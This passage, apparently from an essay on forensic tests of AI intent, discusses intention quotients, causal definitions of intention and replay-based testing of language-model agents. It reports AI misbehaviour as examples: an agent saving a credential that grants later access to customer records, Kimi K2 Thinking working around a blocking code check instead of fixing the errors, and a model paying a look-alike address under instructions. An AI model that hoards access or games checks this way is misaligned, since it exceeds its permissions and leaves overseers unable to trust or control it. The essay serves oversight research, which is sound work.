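| Save in shared notes | 90% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Save in private memory | 90% | 10% | 0.2 | 0 |
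| Ask each time | 60% | 0% | 0 | Excluded |

Without the private memory, the restriction would leave the shared notes as the only place to save. The agency would be 0 and there would be no quotient to calculate. That is the right result, because the choice would not be evidence that the agent wanted later access. With the private memory, the agency is 0.4 and the shared notes score 1. This score is a better reason for suspicion than the original 1, though the agent could still have chosen the shared notes out of habit.

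The investigator can test the choice more directly by resampling it with a key that works only for this job and so gives no later access, as in the earlier test of the saved token. This test is much less informative when the only alternative is asking a person. An agent that wanted both the job done and later access would still save the key, since 90% is better than 60%. The investigator would learn that later access was not necessary for the choice, but not whether the agent also wanted it.

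### Intention in causal models

Definitions based on causal models, which state how each fact in a situation depends on the others, can deal with mixed motives. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have acted differently had the act not affected that outcome. Applying this definition requires the agent's own probabilities and utilities (numbers for how much it values each result).

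In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis intends Rufus's death, because he would not have planted the bomb if it made no difference to Rufus. Sibella's death is an unintended side effect, since he would have planted the bomb even if it made no difference to her.

The test of intention applied to the saved token comes from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which builds on the earlier definition and treats side effects the same way. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. The intention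 quotient can't distinguish the two results. If the fire always brings both and neither happens without it, Bob scores 1 on each.

Calling a foreseen side effect unintended doesn't always excuse it. In law, indirect intent covers the almost certain side effects of what someone wants, so a person who bombs a plane for an insurance payout has indirectly intended the passengers' deaths. Ward and colleagues say their definition leaves out indirect intent. An investigator who uses their definition to conclude that an agent did not intend to expose customer records should therefore say separately whether the agent knew that exposure was nearly certain.

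But anything an agent does as a means to its goal counts as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans. If a backup run saved a token so that later runs could open the records and finish a report faster, it intended that access, even if the records themselves were not its goal.

The simple version of both tests fails when someone has mixed motives. Suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. Taking away one reason would not stop him, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death. Both papers solve this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that together account for the choice, which for Louis contains both deaths.

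An agent that wants to finish the job and also values later access has two reasons to save the key, and the investigator has to remove each of them. The table shows what three kinds of agent would do if the only alternative to saving the key were asking for it.

| What the investigator arranges | Wants only the job done | Also wants later access | Saves keys by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Saves | Saves | Saves |
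| Later access is impossible | Saves | Saves | Saves |
| The job will succeed anyway | No reason to save | Saves | Saves |
| Both | No reason to save | No reason to save | Saves |

An investigator needs the third arrangement to detect a wish for later access, and the fourth to tell that wish from habit. One who tried only the second would clear all three agents.

The answer also depends on which alternative the investigator compares the act with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working, he intends both results, but if it was another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, saving the key looks like ordinary work if the alternative was asking for it, but needs a different explanation if the alternative was using the private memory.

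The result also depends on which variables the model uses. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. The person counts as intending only to hit the man if the model represents hitting him and killing him as separate facts, but as intending his death if it represents them as one. An investigator who describes the backup run's act as "saving the key to the customer records" has similarly merged two facts that the agent may have treated as separate.

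The two definitions differ on outcomes that an agent can't influence. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intend such an outcome under the 2018 definition. They prove that under their own definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if it believes its decision is a cause of that outcome. A backup run that did not know other runs could read its notes therefore cannot, under their definition, have intended those runs to use the token.

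The intention quotient does not take into account what the agent believed. The thesis gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads speed-limit signs of 30 as 80. It speeds up in every slow zone, so it shows evidence of intentional speeding, although it is trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users the fault is equivalent to intentional speeding. The danger is the same, but the car's purpose is different, and this affects the repair. A better sign reader would fix this car but not one that meant to speed.

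### Testing language models

Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test, in which the investigator fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin right in front of the trained agent, it still ran to the end. It had never been trying to get the coin, though nobody could have known that from the training levels, where reaching the coin meant reaching the end. The intention quotient would not have distinguished the two goals on those levels either.

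The test sometimes gave sensible results for GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

In another trial that went wrong, GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The model probably refused because the added sentence named the explosive, which either revealed what the text was or made the model weigh the risk differently. Taken literally, though, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it stopped once the user already knew. An investigator who edits a transcript to say that a key "no longer opens the customer records"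 could make the same mistake, because the edit mentions the records. Changing the key's permissions without comment is safer.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much research describing AI misalignment in human terms over-interprets models' behaviour, partly because it includes too few causal interventions. The explosives example shows that an intervention can also mislead when it changes more than the researcher intended.

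### A world nobody can write down

Unlike a behavioural test, the intention quotient requires finding the best and worst policies open to the agent. The crossing had about 120,000 states, and a program could search them all for those policies. An agent with a command line and an internet connection has no such list of states, or even of actions, since it can write any text. The best and worst policies found depend on which options the investigator thinks of. If the agent in the toy case could also have posted the key to the whole company, making later access certain, *Pmax* would rise to 100%, and the quotient for saving it in shared notes would fall from 1 to 0.5, although the agent had done nothing different.

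Open-ended text also makes it harder to say what counts as the same action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that chooses action 2, which means hiding from a bear. In a second scenario with a lion, action 2 means facing the animal, so predicting the same choice would treat a cautious agent as a brave one. The paper's method therefore predicts the action's meaning instead of its wording. Someone counting how often an agent saves a key would likewise have to include copies in a log file or a script, not just the line in the notes.

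The investigator also cannot write down a language model's policy, only sample it by replaying a decision many times, as Anthropic did with its own transcripts. If the agent saved the key in 18 of 20 replays and asked for it in the other two, the estimated quotient would be 0.9. But 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of about 70% to 97%, so the real quotient could be below the 0.75 threshold. The 50% chance of later access would also be an estimate, because it depends on what future runs do. Replays also need the original conditions, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, points out that live outside services may be impossible to reproduce.

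A low score can also reflect incompetence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's abilities from subtasks and then measures how fully it uses them on a larger task. The quotient does not adjust for ability, so an agent that tried to leak a key and failed for lack of skill could look innocent.

A more practical approach for language models is to vary the suspected reason gradually. The Alignment Forum post describes such a test, in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a code library. Errors already in the library blocked the change, and in 13% of runs the model found a way around the block instead of fixing them. Its reasoning suggested that it wanted to avoid the work. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workarounds became steadily rarer, as that explanation predicted. They found no sign that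 the model tried to hide what it had done, though they accept that their test could have missed it. If an agent had saved a key, investigators could widen the key's access in stages and see whether the agent saves it more often.

The post also suggests a way to test the investigators. It uses two versions of a model that both sent money to a look-alike address, one letter different from the right one. One version had instructions to do this. For the other, the look-alike had replaced the right address everywhere, so the model paid the only address it could see. A good method should incriminate the first model and clear the second, but a score based only on where the money went would be the same for both.

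### Picking the goal after the harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, one obstacle would remain. The thesis recommends setting the thresholds beforehand, but the outcome it tests is the one that occurred. An investigator who asks whether the agent was trying to bring about the breach chose that question because the breach happened.

This matters because outcomes that have happened tend to score highly. When an agent chooses between two options, its quotient is either 0 or 1 for every outcome the choice affects, since one option must make the outcome more likely than the other. Suppose saving a key affects 20 possible later events, raising ten of them from 10% to 60% and lowering the other ten from 60% to 10%. The agency is 0.5 for each event, which is high enough for the test to give a verdict. After the agent saves the key, about seven of the events will happen on average, six from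 the first group and one from the second. An investigator who starts from one of those seven will therefore find a quotient of 1 about 86% of the time, even if the agent had none of the events in mind.

To avoid taking the goal only from the harm, an investigator could ask reviewers who know the agent's task and permissions, but not what happened later, to list the purposes the step might have served. The investigator would then calculate the quotient for each purpose and for the harm. For the saved token, that means scoring access to the customer records and to everything else the token opened, such as the payroll files and the test server. If saving the token scores 1 for all of them, the score can't show that the agent was after the records.
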